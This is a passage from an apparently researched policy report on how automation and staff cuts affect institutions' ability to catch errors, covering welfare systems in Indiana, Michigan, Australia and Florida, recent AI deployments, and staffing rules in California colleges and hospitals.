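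Some AI failures are invisible to experts who look at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. A nurse or doctor sees only a few alerts and can't calculate a miss rate from them. A statistician with access to the records could have found the problem, but keeping more clinicians at the bedside probably would not have revealed it.

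### Why these studies can't show what happens over a decade

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after a task that lasted at most 35 minutes. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a programmer who scored 50% that day would catch up within a month of using the library or fall further behind with each new tool she half learns. The colonoscopy studies lasted longer, which makes the effect of AI harder to separate from other changes. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors in which detection without AI did not decline, but they point out that doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

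*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between the two main kinds of data. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover a huge number of people, but they show only the work people get done, not what they could do unaided. The paper states that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Regular tests without AI, given to the same people over several years, would fill some of the gap.

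Comparison groups that don't use AI are also getting harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. A ten-year experiment would have to keep one group of trainees away from tools their colleagues use every day, and the AI would have changed greatly before the results came in. Several of the experiments above used models that are long out of date. When a better model makes fewer errors, people have fewer to catch but also fewer chances to practice catching them.

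The radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions in 2023 were the most experienced, and they had learned to read mammograms before AI could do it. Nobody can yet test radiologists who have used AI throughout a twenty-year career.

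## Cases in which institutions cut staff and automated

Someone who spots an AI system's mistake in an experiment can overrule it, but an office worker may have to persuade a manager, and after staff cuts she may no longer work there. The best-documented cases come from welfare agencies and involve older, rule-based software rather than modern AI. They are still useful because courts and official inquiries recorded what staff knew and whether anyone listened to them.

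### Indiana's welfare contract

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM to process applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Governor Mitch Daniels promised that it would save taxpayers a billion dollars, including nearly $500 million in administrative costs, according to State of Indiana (2006).

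Until then, each caseworker had looked after a set of families and guided them through the process. Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023) describes the new system, in which people applied online or by phone. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors. Their work arrived as separate tasks in a computerized queue, so an applicant spoke to a different person on every call. State employees still made the final decision on each case.

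The new system reached its first counties in October 2007, and the call centers soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing that December, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. A missing document could lead to a denial, and denial letters did not identify the problem. One 80-year-old woman lost a Medicaid payment because she failed to phone a hotline on a day she was in hospital with heart failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). The error rate for food stamp denials and closures had been below the national average from 2001 to 2007. In fiscal 2008 it more than doubled, to just over 13%.

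Some of these errors came from attempts to look efficient. Call center workers sometimes recommended denials early because a closed case counted as timely, so a manager who looked only at processing times would have seen improvement.

Wu and Meyer compared the 59 counties that received the system with most of the other 33. After a year, the system had reduced food stamp enrollment by 15%, cash aid by 24% and Medicaid by 4%. Not everyone who dropped out was entitled to stay. Among people already receiving benefits, the needier ones were more likely to lose them. The people deterred from applying tended to be less needy, which a defender could call good targeting.

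Clients, their relatives and legal aid lawyers noticed the failures first. Federal food stamp officials could also see the delays in Indiana's own monthly reports and recommended that the state postpone further expansion, according to Government Technology's *Feds Suggest Indiana FSSA Halt Welfare Automation Pilot*. The state stopped expanding the system in January 2009, after 15 months. Daniels canceled the contract that October and admitted that replacing caseworkers with call centers "just didn't work".

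IBM and the state blamed each other as they fought in court. IBM's spokesman said there had never been enough caseworkers, and the state said IBM had supervised its main subcontractor, ACS, badly. Caseworkers had begun leaving as early as 2005 because they expected the outsourcing, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal, so Indiana probably lost some expertise. But most of those who remained moved to ACS and took their knowledge of the rules with them. Under the queue, they no longer knew particular families or were responsible for seeing an application through. A caseworker who knew the 80-year-old woman might well have found out that she was in hospital.

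Like USC when it left 2U, Indiana found it hard to take the work back. A lawyer for welfare clients told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the state couldn't simply take back its former employees. Indiana kept ACS on a new eight-year, $638 million contract and built what it called a hybrid system, with local offices and face-to-face meetings. The state's welfare chief told lawmakers that the share of new applications on backlog had fallen by at least 83% in the first two regions to get the system, but they replied that many problems remained (Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana welfare chief says hybrid system succeeding*).

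The rate of wrong food stamp denials and closures fell to 4% in fiscal 2010, less than half the national average. The hybrid system had reached only 21 counties by that June, so it can't explain the whole improvement. Some of the harm lasted at least four years after the state abandoned the IBM system, when Medicaid enrollment was still 2% lower in the affected counties than in the others.

The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had seriously breached the contract, partly because it consistently missed timeliness targets (Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016)). A trial court put the state's damages at $128 million, less about $49.5 million that the state owed IBM, according to Case Clips' *Int’l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019). The state recovered some money a decade after people had lost their benefits.

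### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble after the 2008 crisis. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency began developing new software in 2011. Bridge Magazine reports that the agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, in 2012 and installed the $47 million system, called MiDAS, in 2013.

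MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions that lead to a decision. Failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud (Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)). One form asked people why they thought they were entitled to benefits, and a lawyer for claimants said that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" was automatically classed as fraudulent.

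The system also averaged people's earnings across a quarter. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 early in a 13-week quarter, before his employer laid him off, and nothing afterward. According to a federal lawsuit, MiDAS divided that sum over the whole quarter, or about $724 a week, including weeks when he had no job, so he appeared to be hiding income while he claimed benefits. The agency usually added a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a $3,000 mistake became a $15,000 debt before interest.

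Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. An agency that expected to uncover neglected fraud could easily see the increase as a success. Michigan Public (2015) reported that state officials were still saying in August 2015 that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

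| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of about a third as many cases. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than at judging intent, which is the part of the job that most needs a person.

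Investigators seem to have helped, but they still left many wrong findings in place. The agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% may partly reflect their getting easier or clearer cases. They may have missed errors because they deferred to the computer, had too little time after the layoffs, or worked to a poor standard of what counts as fraud. The agency's decisions remained unreliable after it stopped letting the computer decide alone. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them, although people are more likely to appeal a decision that is wrong.

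Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, said that agency staff had already told him in 2014 that the computer should not be making these decisions, and that they "weren't getting anywhere inside the agency". Grifka, a claimant, took his pay stubs to the agency's office three times and spoke to three employees, none of whom could correct the error. The MiDAS training guide described the computer as ultimately performing all the agency's functions, so it is not surprising that staff felt unable to overrule it.

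People outside the agency forced it to turn off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. Gray and a co-author had written to the US Department of Labor that year, and lawyers had filed the federal lawsuit. The settlement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) then made the new practices binding. Repairing the harm took much longer, with the agency still refunding more than $20.8 million in August 2017 and a court approving another $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

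The agency hired a new head from Utah's unemployment program, set up an investigations division and asked its staff how to improve the system. Staff sent in many suggestions. Carr reports that the state also hired Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS. These reforms helped the agency act on what its staff knew, but they did not restore the 400 jobs.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government made the same mistake about earnings on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019 it compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When it had no fortnightly figures from an employer, it assumed the recipient had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year.

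Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, compliance officers asked employers for missing details about welfare recipients' income. The government largely removed that step to save money, and left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the alleged debts. It unlawfully raised debts against more than 400,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the government had ample warning. In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, explained the errors to her superiors in detail. The government kept using the method until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

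Robodebt is hard to blame on a shortage of expertise. The Commission's evidence shows that senior officials disregarded warnings from lawyers who recognized the legal problem and from frontline staff who recognized the practical one. If there had been more lawyers and frontline staff, officials would probably have disregarded their warnings too.

### Florida's better results

Florida's welfare department cut staff and automated without the kind of collapse seen in Indiana. In 2003 the state legislature ordered the department to redesign its work and spend less. *Modernization of the Food Stamp Program in Florida* (Cody, Nogales and Martin, 2008) reports that the department cut its workforce from 6,447 to 4,109 between 2004 and 2006, and closed 62 of its 145 service centers. Annual costs fell by $73 million, or 25%.

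Florida, like Indiana, replaced personal caseworkers with online applications, call centers and whichever employee was free. Most clients in Cody and colleagues' discussion groups thought the new system was better overall, although they missed having someone who knew their case. This suggests that Indiana's failure had causes besides the loss of caseworkers.

Florida asked clients for less than Indiana did. It shortened most interviews from an hour to 15 minutes or less and stopped requiring proof of many expenses and assets. It kept longer interviews for the less than 10% of cases that showed signs of likely error, such as expenses above income. Indiana required clients to resubmit papers that it held only as hard copies. Florida's own employees, who knew the eligibility rules, also wrote most of the software and kept improving it. The department kept checking samples of its decisions, and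 it dropped a relaxed rule about proof of income when those checks showed that the rule was letting errors through.

Florida's results were mixed. Staff complained that the department had made the cuts too fast, before the technology was ready. The legislature's evaluators found in *ACCESS Improved Productivity; Additional Refinements Would Better Manage Workload* (OPPAGA, 2008) that productivity had risen but applications had risen faster, which slowed processing. Food stamp enrollment slowed most in counties where offices had closed. Cody and colleagues did not design their study to separate the effects of the redesign from those of the hurricanes and falling unemployment during the same years.

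Florida's record on payment errors, which include both overpayments and underpayments, is especially hard to interpret.

| Federal fiscal year | Florida's reported error rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 8.4% | 4.6% to 5.6% in groups of other states |
| 2009 | 0.7% | 4.36% nationally |
| 2010 | 0.78% | 3.81% nationally |
| 2025 | 12.97% | 10.62% nationally |

The rate was under 6% in 2004, so it rose during the cuts. By 2009 Florida had the lowest rate in the country and received a federal bonus of almost $7.8 million, according to *FY 2009 SNAP High Performance Bonuses*. (SNAP is the current name for food stamps.) *FY 2010 SNAP High Performance Bonuses* (2011) shows that Florida ranked first again the next year, and at that point the redesign appeared very successful.

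States measure their own error rates, however, and the federal government came to doubt Florida's figures. It alleged that from 2010 the department had biased its quality checks to make the error rate look lower. Florida agreed to pay $17.5 million and give up $14.7 million in bonuses, without any finding of liability (U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*). Employees in several states had complained that consultants' advice led reviewers to play down errors instead of using them to improve decisions. The allegation doesn't cover the 2009 figure, which may be accurate. But a later federal review found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies (USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*). A low reported rate from this period is therefore weak evidence of good work in any state.

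In 2026 Florida's legislature budgeted $4 million for an AI system to catch these errors, according to WLRN's *SNAP error rate lowered, but still too high* (2026). Under a new federal law, states with error rates of 10% or more must pay 15% of the cost of food benefits, which for Florida would be nearly $1 billion a year. Such a large penalty makes checking worth paying for, as the economic models predict, but it also gives the state a much stronger reason to report a low rate than the old bonuses did. The agency will need people who can tell whether the new system has reduced errors or only the number of errors that reviewers find.

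### Recent cases involving AI

There is less public evidence so far about companies that replace staff with modern AI, because no court or inquiry has made them disclose what their employees knew.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. The affected workers knew how busy the phones were, and their union could make the bank respond. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, whereas Michigan's agents had tried for a year or more without success.

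Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Either the satisfaction scores were an incomplete measure of quality or the service got worse after the announcement. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, though the AI still handles most customer chats. Customer service agents are fairly easy to replace, unlike experienced radiologists or benefits investigators.

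The third case involves a failure to check AI output, but no staff cuts are known to have caused it. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalize jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

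Rudge could spot the false references because he knew the field. Deloitte and the department presumably both employed people who could have looked them up, and a junior researcher could have done it in an afternoon. The case shows that employing experts doesn't prevent such errors if nobody is assigned to check for them. Publication also mattered, because an outsider can't find errors in a report that stays inside a department.

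### What case reports leave out

Cases like these can't be used to estimate how often automation fails, because investigators look into failures more than successes. Suppose 100 agencies automate and 20 of them fail. If inquiries expose 10 of the failures and researchers write up four of the successes, a reader will find 10 failures among 14 cases, an apparent failure rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%.

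In the same example, the other ten failures produce no case report. They probably include failures at the agencies least able to notice errors, so the published cases may overstate how common failure is while missing the worst losses of oversight. The failures in Indiana, Michigan and Australia came to light partly because their victims had lost benefits or received a bill. Complaints are rare when people receive too much money or students learn too little, and there were none from California's ghost students because they were fake.

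In Michigan and in Robodebt, people inside the agency recognized the error and reported it, but those in charge did not act. Indiana is harder to classify because it lost some caseworkers and reorganized the rest so that none of them knew a whole case. None of the three is a clear example of an institution with nobody left who could recognize the error, perhaps because such institutions are rare, because automation is too recent to have produced many, or because an institution in that condition has no one who can tell an inquiry what went wrong.

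## Staffing rules in higher education and their record

A minimum staffing rule can take effect earlier than a court ruling or an inquiry because it keeps qualified people in place before anything fails. California's community colleges have had three staffing rules for more than 30 years. The state chancellor's office oversees all three.

| Rule | What it counts | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
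| 75% goal | Share of credit teaching done by full-time faculty | None | 18 of 73 districts had ever reached it by 2023 |
| Faculty Obligation Number | Number of full-time faculty | Lost revenue for each missing post | 71 of 72 districts met it in fall 2025 |
| Fifty Percent Law | Share of spending that goes to classroom instructors | Withheld state funding | 70 of 73 districts complied in 2024–25 |

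### The 75% goal

In 1988 California's legislature recognized a goal of having full-time faculty teach at least 75% of credit hours, but it set no penalty for missing it. The California State Auditor's *Increasing Full-Time Faculty and Diversity Remains a Challenge* (2023) found that only 18 districts had reached 75% since 1999, when the data begin, and that none had stayed there for more than five years. Statewide, the full-time share fell from 65% in 2003 to 55% in 2015, then rose to nearly 60% by 2021.

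Even these figures overstate the share of teaching done by full-time faculty in some districts. The chancellor's office counts full-time employees instead of the hours they teach, so it includes librarians, counselors and professors on sabbatical, and leaves out the part-timers who cover for them. When the auditors counted credit hours in the Kern district, the full-time share was 56%, compared with 65% on the official measure. In two of the other three districts they examined, the two measures nearly agreed, so no single correction would fix the official figures for every district.

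Cost is the obvious reason for falling short. In 2021 the chancellor's office estimated that a full-time teacher cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits, while part-timers teaching the same load cost about $45,000. The legislature tried to close the gap by giving districts an extra $50 million a year from 2018–19 and another $100 million a year from 2021–22 to hire full-time faculty.

The four districts in the audit did not all use this money as the legislature intended. Foothill–De Anza spent $2.6 million of it on part-timers in 2021–22, explaining that hiring a full-time teacher can take a year. San Diego left about $4 million unspent and didn't notice until the audit. Kern and Los Rios had not tracked the money separately, so they couldn't show that it had created any new posts. Some of the rise in the full-time share may also have come from colleges using fewer part-timers as enrollment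 fell.

The California Legislature considered a bill in 2019, SB 777, that would have made each district close part of its gap every year. The auditor was still recommending yearly targets in 2023. Section 87891 of the California Education Code now requires districts to report each March on the share of their teaching done by full-time faculty and on how they spent the hiring money.

### How the minimum number works

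The Faculty Obligation Number (FON) is the number of full-time faculty a district must employ. Each district started from the number it had in 1988–89, according to a summary from De Anza College, and its obligation changes with enrollment.

San Francisco's figures in the Chancellor's Office's *Full-Time Faculty Obligation Number (FON) Workbook* show the calculation for fall 2025:

1. The district's previous number was 151.1.
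2. The state had funded the equivalent of 11,940.81 full-time credit students and now expected to fund 10,639.20.
3. The state was about 2.4% short of the money to pay for those students, so the office cut the new figure to 10,383.3, which is 13.04% below the old one.
4. A cut of 13.04% in 151.1 is 19.7 posts, which the office rounded to 20, giving a new minimum of 131.1.

The office repeats the calculation later in the year, and the district has to meet whichever result is lower.

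Because the formula starts from 1988–89, it preserves old differences between districts. In the fall 2025 calculation, Merced was required to have 182.7 full-time faculty, or one for every 51 funded students. San Francisco, which had more funded students, was required to have one for every 79.

The number also falls more easily than it rises. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Section 51025*, it drops automatically when enrollment falls, but it rises with enrollment only if the system's governing board decides that the state budget contains enough money. This may help explain the California State Auditor's finding that the statewide minimum shrank slightly over 20 years.

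The penalty is better designed. For each missing post, the district loses the average cost of a full-time teacher minus the cost of part-timers to teach the same classes, or about $86,000 on the 2021 estimates. That is roughly what the district saves by leaving the post empty, so a district below its minimum gains almost nothing by replacing another professor with adjuncts. But in years when the board finds the budget inadequate, the regulation lets the chancellor defer the penalty and lets a district choose to maintain its full-time percentage instead of its number.

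### Whether the floor did better than the goal

Districts meet the minimum far more often than the goal, mainly because the minimum is much lower. *Fall 2026 Compliance FON* (2026), a table from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, lists 18,891 full-time faculty statewide in fall 2025, 21% more than the 15,584 the rule required. San Francisco had 339, which was 27 fewer than in fall 2023 but still far above its minimum of 131.

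In fall 2025, the faculty at Cuesta College, in the San Luis Obispo district, was 55% full-time, 20 points short of the goal, but the district had 24% more full-time faculty than its floor required. The floor is a number of full-time faculty, so a district can meet it however many part-timers it hires. Statewide, the full-time share fell from 65% to 55% while the floor was in force.

Still, the floor seems to matter for districts close to it. Only Victor Valley fell short of its minimum in fall 2025, by three posts. The statewide minimum then rose by 11% for fall 2026, and 16 districts had fewer full-time faculty than their new minimums would require. Together they were about 250 posts short, including 59 at Kern.

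In *Faculty Obligation Number (FON) Overview and Staffing Considerations*, Medlin (2026) told the Kern district's budget committee that the human resources department tracks hires, retirements and resignations against the FON throughout the year. The department makes no such calculation for support staff or managers, because the state sets no minimum for them. If money is short, the faculty minimum could shift cuts to lab technicians and other staff who have no such protection.

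In October 2022, the Rancho Santiago Community College District (RSCCD) in Orange County expected to have 324 full-time faculty, below its required minimum of 356. Its budget papers, *Handouts Regarding FON* (2022), put the cost of nine new hires at $955,170. A year later the district reported 358 full-time faculty, although its minimum had dropped to 305. The threat of a penalty probably helped, but the state had also just tripled its funding for faculty hiring.

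The binding floor has done better than the aspirational goal in the limited sense that it gives districts near it a reason to fill full-time posts, but it has not stopped the shift to adjuncts. Nobody knows how many more posts colleges would have cut without it, because every district except Calbright, the new online college, has been subject to it, so there is no similar group for comparison.

### The Fifty Percent Law

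California's Fifty Percent Law, which dates from 1961, requires each district to spend at least half of its day-to-day education budget on the pay and benefits of classroom instructors and their aides. Its backers wanted smaller classes and feared that districts were hiring too many people outside the classroom. The law is unrelated to the federal 50 percent rule, which once limited online study.

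The California State Auditor's *Oversight of the 50 Percent Law Is Ineffective* (2025) criticizes both the law and its enforcement. A district can comply by paying its current instructors more, so the law doesn't guarantee more instructors or smaller classes. The state doesn't collect data on class sizes, so nobody can tell whether classes have shrunk. Counselors' and librarians' salaries count toward a district's total spending but not toward its spending on instructors, so hiring them makes it harder to comply, even though they help students.

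Seven of the ten districts the auditors examined had overstated their compliance. Some counted software licenses and maintenance contracts as instructors' salaries, and Los Rios counted senior IT technicians as teaching aides. Napa, Redwoods and San Diego would have fallen below 50% in several years if some of these errors had been corrected. The districts' own accountants missed the errors, and the chancellor's office relied on the accountants. The State Auditor had found similar problems in 2000 and made eight recommendations, but the office had fully carried out only one.

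Enforcement was even weaker. The office had not withheld money from any district for breaking this law in the previous decade. Most of the districts that admitted breaking it rely on local property taxes and receive none of the state funding the office could withhold. San Mateo reported spending between 40% and 42% on instructors every year from 2020–21 to 2024–25.

The law also failed to stop growth outside the classroom. Between 2013–14 and 2023–24, the number of administrators rose by 45% and the number of faculty by 3%. The auditors doubted the precision of these figures, with good reason. State data showed a 45% rise in San Mateo's administrators, but San Mateo's payroll showed 17%. Grants pay for some administrators, and the law's calculation excludes most grant spending.

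Yet the law clearly influences budgets. In 2024–25, 35 of the 73 districts spent between 50% and 51% on instructors, according to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *2026 Fifty Percent Law Report* (2026). It is unlikely that so many districts landed just above the line by accident. Solano reported spending about $600 less than half of its $67.8 million budget on instructors, which the office rounded to 50.00% and accepted.

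Some of this bunching comes from accounting changes, which let a district reach the threshold without hiring anyone. Districts may legally move a utility bill to a fund that the calculation leaves out, and the chancellor's office advises them on how to "fine tune" their figures. Redwoods and San Diego told the auditors that if they had known of their errors in time, they would have adjusted other spending to comply.

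The Faculty Association of California Community Colleges (FACCC) defends the law in *Protecting the 50% Law*. It argues that districts already have plenty of flexibility, since instruction receives only about 37% of their total budgets once restricted funds are included. It also warns that repeal would bring larger classes and more reliance on contingent faculty. The first warning is plausible, but the second is less so, because adjuncts' pay counts toward the 50% as professors' pay does.

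FACCC and the auditor disagree less than the audit's title suggests. Both are open to counting counselors and librarians as instructors and raising the threshold to compensate. FACCC also wants a minimum ratio of instructional staff to students, which would address the auditor's complaint that a spending rule can't control class size.

### What the law means for buying AI

A 1961 law allows college districts to buy AI but limits how much of the money can come from teachers' pay. It requires a district to spend at least 50% of its day-to-day budget on instructors. For example, a district that spent $52 million of a $100 million budget on instructors would be able to move up to $2 million from teaching to AI licenses. A district already at 50% can't move anything unless it also cuts other spending.

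The auditor suggested that the legislature consider leaving instructional technology out of the calculation so that colleges could modernize without penalty. The district in the same example could then move $4 million from teaching to software, twice as much as under the current rule, because teaching would need to be only half of the remaining $96 million, or $48 million. Raising the threshold could offset this, but the auditor proposed a higher threshold to balance the inclusion of counselors and librarians, not the exclusion of technology.

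The protection still has gaps. A district can pay for software from a grant, or maintain its spending on instructors by employing fewer of them at higher pay. The law also doesn't require that the remaining instructors have time to check what the software does.

### Accreditors' rules

Accreditors, the private bodies that certify colleges and programs, also set staffing rules. The American Bar Association's 2024–25 standards for law schools require full-time faculty to teach substantially all of the first third of each student's coursework. Full-time faculty must also teach either more than half of all credit hours or two thirds of total student contact hours. A school that violates these standards could lose its accreditation, and most states have traditionally required bar applicants to hold a degree from an accredited school.

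AACSB, which accredits business schools, uses a measure closer to oversight capacity. Under its 2020 standards, it expects "participating" faculty to do at least 75% of a school's teaching and at least 60% in each discipline. These are faculty who take part in the school's work beyond their own classes, such as advising students or helping to set policy. They don't have to be full-time, and a full-time teacher who only teaches may not qualify. AACSB also expects at least 90% of faculty resources to come from people who meet one of its definitions of a qualified teacher. These definitions combine academic preparation or professional experience with continuing activity in the field.

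It is hard to tell whether either rule improves teaching. Accredited schools differ from unaccredited ones in money, prestige and students, so comparing their graduates would not reveal much about the effect of staffing. Because of the rules, law and business schools may well have kept more full-time or involved faculty than they would otherwise have employed, but their programs also tend to bring in enough tuition to pay for those faculty.

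### Laws that require a human teacher

In 2024, California passed AB 2370, which requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for teaching it. The original bill would have gone further by barring colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching and regular interaction with students. In August 2025, Illinois passed HB 1859, which requires qualified people to teach community college courses and forbids colleges to use AI as the sole source of instruction, but allows faculty to use AI to support their teaching.

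These laws rule out a course with no teacher, but they have no equivalent of a nurse staffing ratio, so one teacher can have any number of students. They also do not control how many hours she must spend with them or how easily the college can dismiss her. Suppose a college names one qualified adjunct as the instructor of record for 40 online sections of 50 students each, and AI does the teaching and marking. If she spends 20 hours a week looking at students' work, each of the 2,000 students gets 36 seconds a week. This example only modestly exaggerates the case of the astronomy adjunct described earlier.

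Federal rules come closer to regulating what the teacher does. An online course must include regular and substantive interaction between students and instructors, or the government treats it as a correspondence course. Congress ended the 50 percent rule for online study in 2006 but kept similar limits for correspondence study, so a college that relies mainly on correspondence courses can lose access to federal student aid.

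The Education Department's inspector general applied this requirement to Western Governors University (WGU), a large nonprofit online university, in 2017. WGU's students worked at their own pace, and the university divided the teacher's job among different employees. One kept students on track, another answered questions about the subject and a third graded their work. The inspector general decided that the mentors who kept students on track were not instructors, because they did not teach the subject. The audit therefore found that 69 of the 102 courses examined lacked the required interaction, and it recommended that WGU return about $713 million in federal aid.

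In January 2019 the department decided that WGU owed nothing, citing the ambiguity of the law and guidance at the time. WGU's defenders argued that its students got regular attention from several specialists, which might be better than occasional attention from one professor. The inspector general was concerned that a student could finish a course with very little contact with anyone who knew the subject. The audit examined how WGU designed its courses and did not measure what students learned, so it doesn't show which side was right about quality.

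The department has since written clearer rules, which took effect in July 2021. Substantive interaction must include at least two of five kinds of activity, such as direct instruction, feedback on coursework and answering questions about the subject. To make the interaction regular, the instructor must offer it on a predictable schedule, monitor students' progress and step in when someone is struggling. The rules also define an instructor as an individual who meets the accreditor's qualifications, a definition that appears to exclude software.

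This protects oversight better than naming an instructor of record, because a teacher who gives feedback has to see some of the students' work. But the federal rules set no minimum number of minutes or maximum class size. They also let a college give the contact hours to a new adjunct each term, who may not stay long enough to notice a problem with the course.

### The case against staffing rules

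Colleges object first to the cost. If California's 18,891 full-time faculty are still about 60% of the total, reaching 75% would take roughly 4,700 more. At $86,000 each, that comes to about $400 million a year, or 4% of the districts' day-to-day education spending. This is affordable in principle but well over twice the $150 million a year the state set aside for such hiring. FACCC points to reserves that averaged over 35% of expenditures by 2021–22. But a tenured professor may stay for 30 years, and reserves can pay for a new post for only a few of them.

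Part-time faculty, who are cheaper to employ, could also lose out. The chancellor's office told the California State Auditor that a strict focus on classroom hours might lead colleges to lay them off. None of the four districts in that audit had a procedure for turning part-time posts into full-time ones, so an experienced adjunct might have to compete for the full-time job that replaced her own.

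Districts also want to decide what their students need. A district might gain more from a counselor than from another professor, and a formula based on its faculty in 1988–89 can't account for this. The California State Auditor found that student outcomes appeared to improve over five years even as the number of administrators grew, which counts against the view that all spending outside the classroom is wasted. But success measures that depend on passing courses also depend on grades, and the evidence on short-contract teachers showed that grades can rise without better learning.

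The strongest objection to these rules may be that they assume a particular way of teaching. California created Calbright College in 2018 to offer working adults self-paced online courses. From 2019–20 through 2022–23, the college never reported spending more than about 6% of its budget on classroom instructors, too little to comply with the Fifty Percent Law. The chancellor's office exempted it in 2022 but skipped part of the legally required process.

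By 2024–25 Calbright had reached 28.85%. At that level of spending, it would need to shift about $4.4 million to instructors to comply. Like San Mateo, it receives no general state funding that the chancellor's office could withhold if it fails to comply.

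## Staffing and skill rules in health care, nuclear power, aviation and AI law

Nobody has measured whether California's college staffing rules improved what students learn. Hospitals record deaths and readmissions, so researchers can test the effects of minimum nurse staffing much more directly. Nuclear plants and airlines have too few accidents for such tests, but their regulators have had to decide how much proof to require before letting a machine replace part of a crew.

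### Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals

In 2004 California became the first American state to limit how many patients a hospital nurse can have at once. The limit is two in intensive care and five on ordinary medical and surgical wards. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, by Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, compared California in 2006 with two states that had no such law, using a survey of 22,336 hospital nurses and the records of 1.1 million surgical patients.

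| | California | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse, medical and surgical wards | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Nurses on those wards with five patients or fewer | 88% | 19% | 33% |
| Nurses whose workload made them miss changes in a patient's condition | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Rise in a surgical patient's odds of dying for each extra patient per nurse | 13% | 10% | 6% |

The third row comes closest to measuring oversight capacity, since nurses are often the first to see that a patient is getting worse. Fewer Californian nurses said they missed such changes, but a third still said they did. Aiken and colleagues used the comparison in the last row, between hospitals within each state, to estimate that California's workloads would have prevented 222 of 1,598 surgical deaths in New Jersey and 264 of 2,479 in Pennsylvania.

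These results are better evidence for having more nurses than for passing a law. More than half of California's hospitals already met the ratios when the state adopted them, and the study covers a single point in time. Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for size, technology, teaching status and about 130 patient characteristics. Earlier studies of the California law found no effect on falls or pressure sores. A later paper on Japanese hospitals, *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules*, describes the research on Californian patients as mixed, but reports that staffing improved. AMN Healthcare, which supplies temporary nurses, helped fund the study by Aiken and colleagues.

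Hospitals mostly did not use more licensed vocational nurses to meet the ratios, although critics had expected them to. Vocational nurses count toward the ratios but have less training than registered nurses. Only 15% of Californian nurses reported more use of vocational nurses, and 25% reported less. California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* describes a later study that also found a rise in skill mix, the proportion of more qualified staff. Hospitals probably preferred registered nurses because vocational nurses can't do all of the same work. Some of the cuts affected staff who don't count toward the ratios. About a third of nurses reported less use of unlicensed care staff, and 27% reported fewer support staff such as cleaners and ward clerks.

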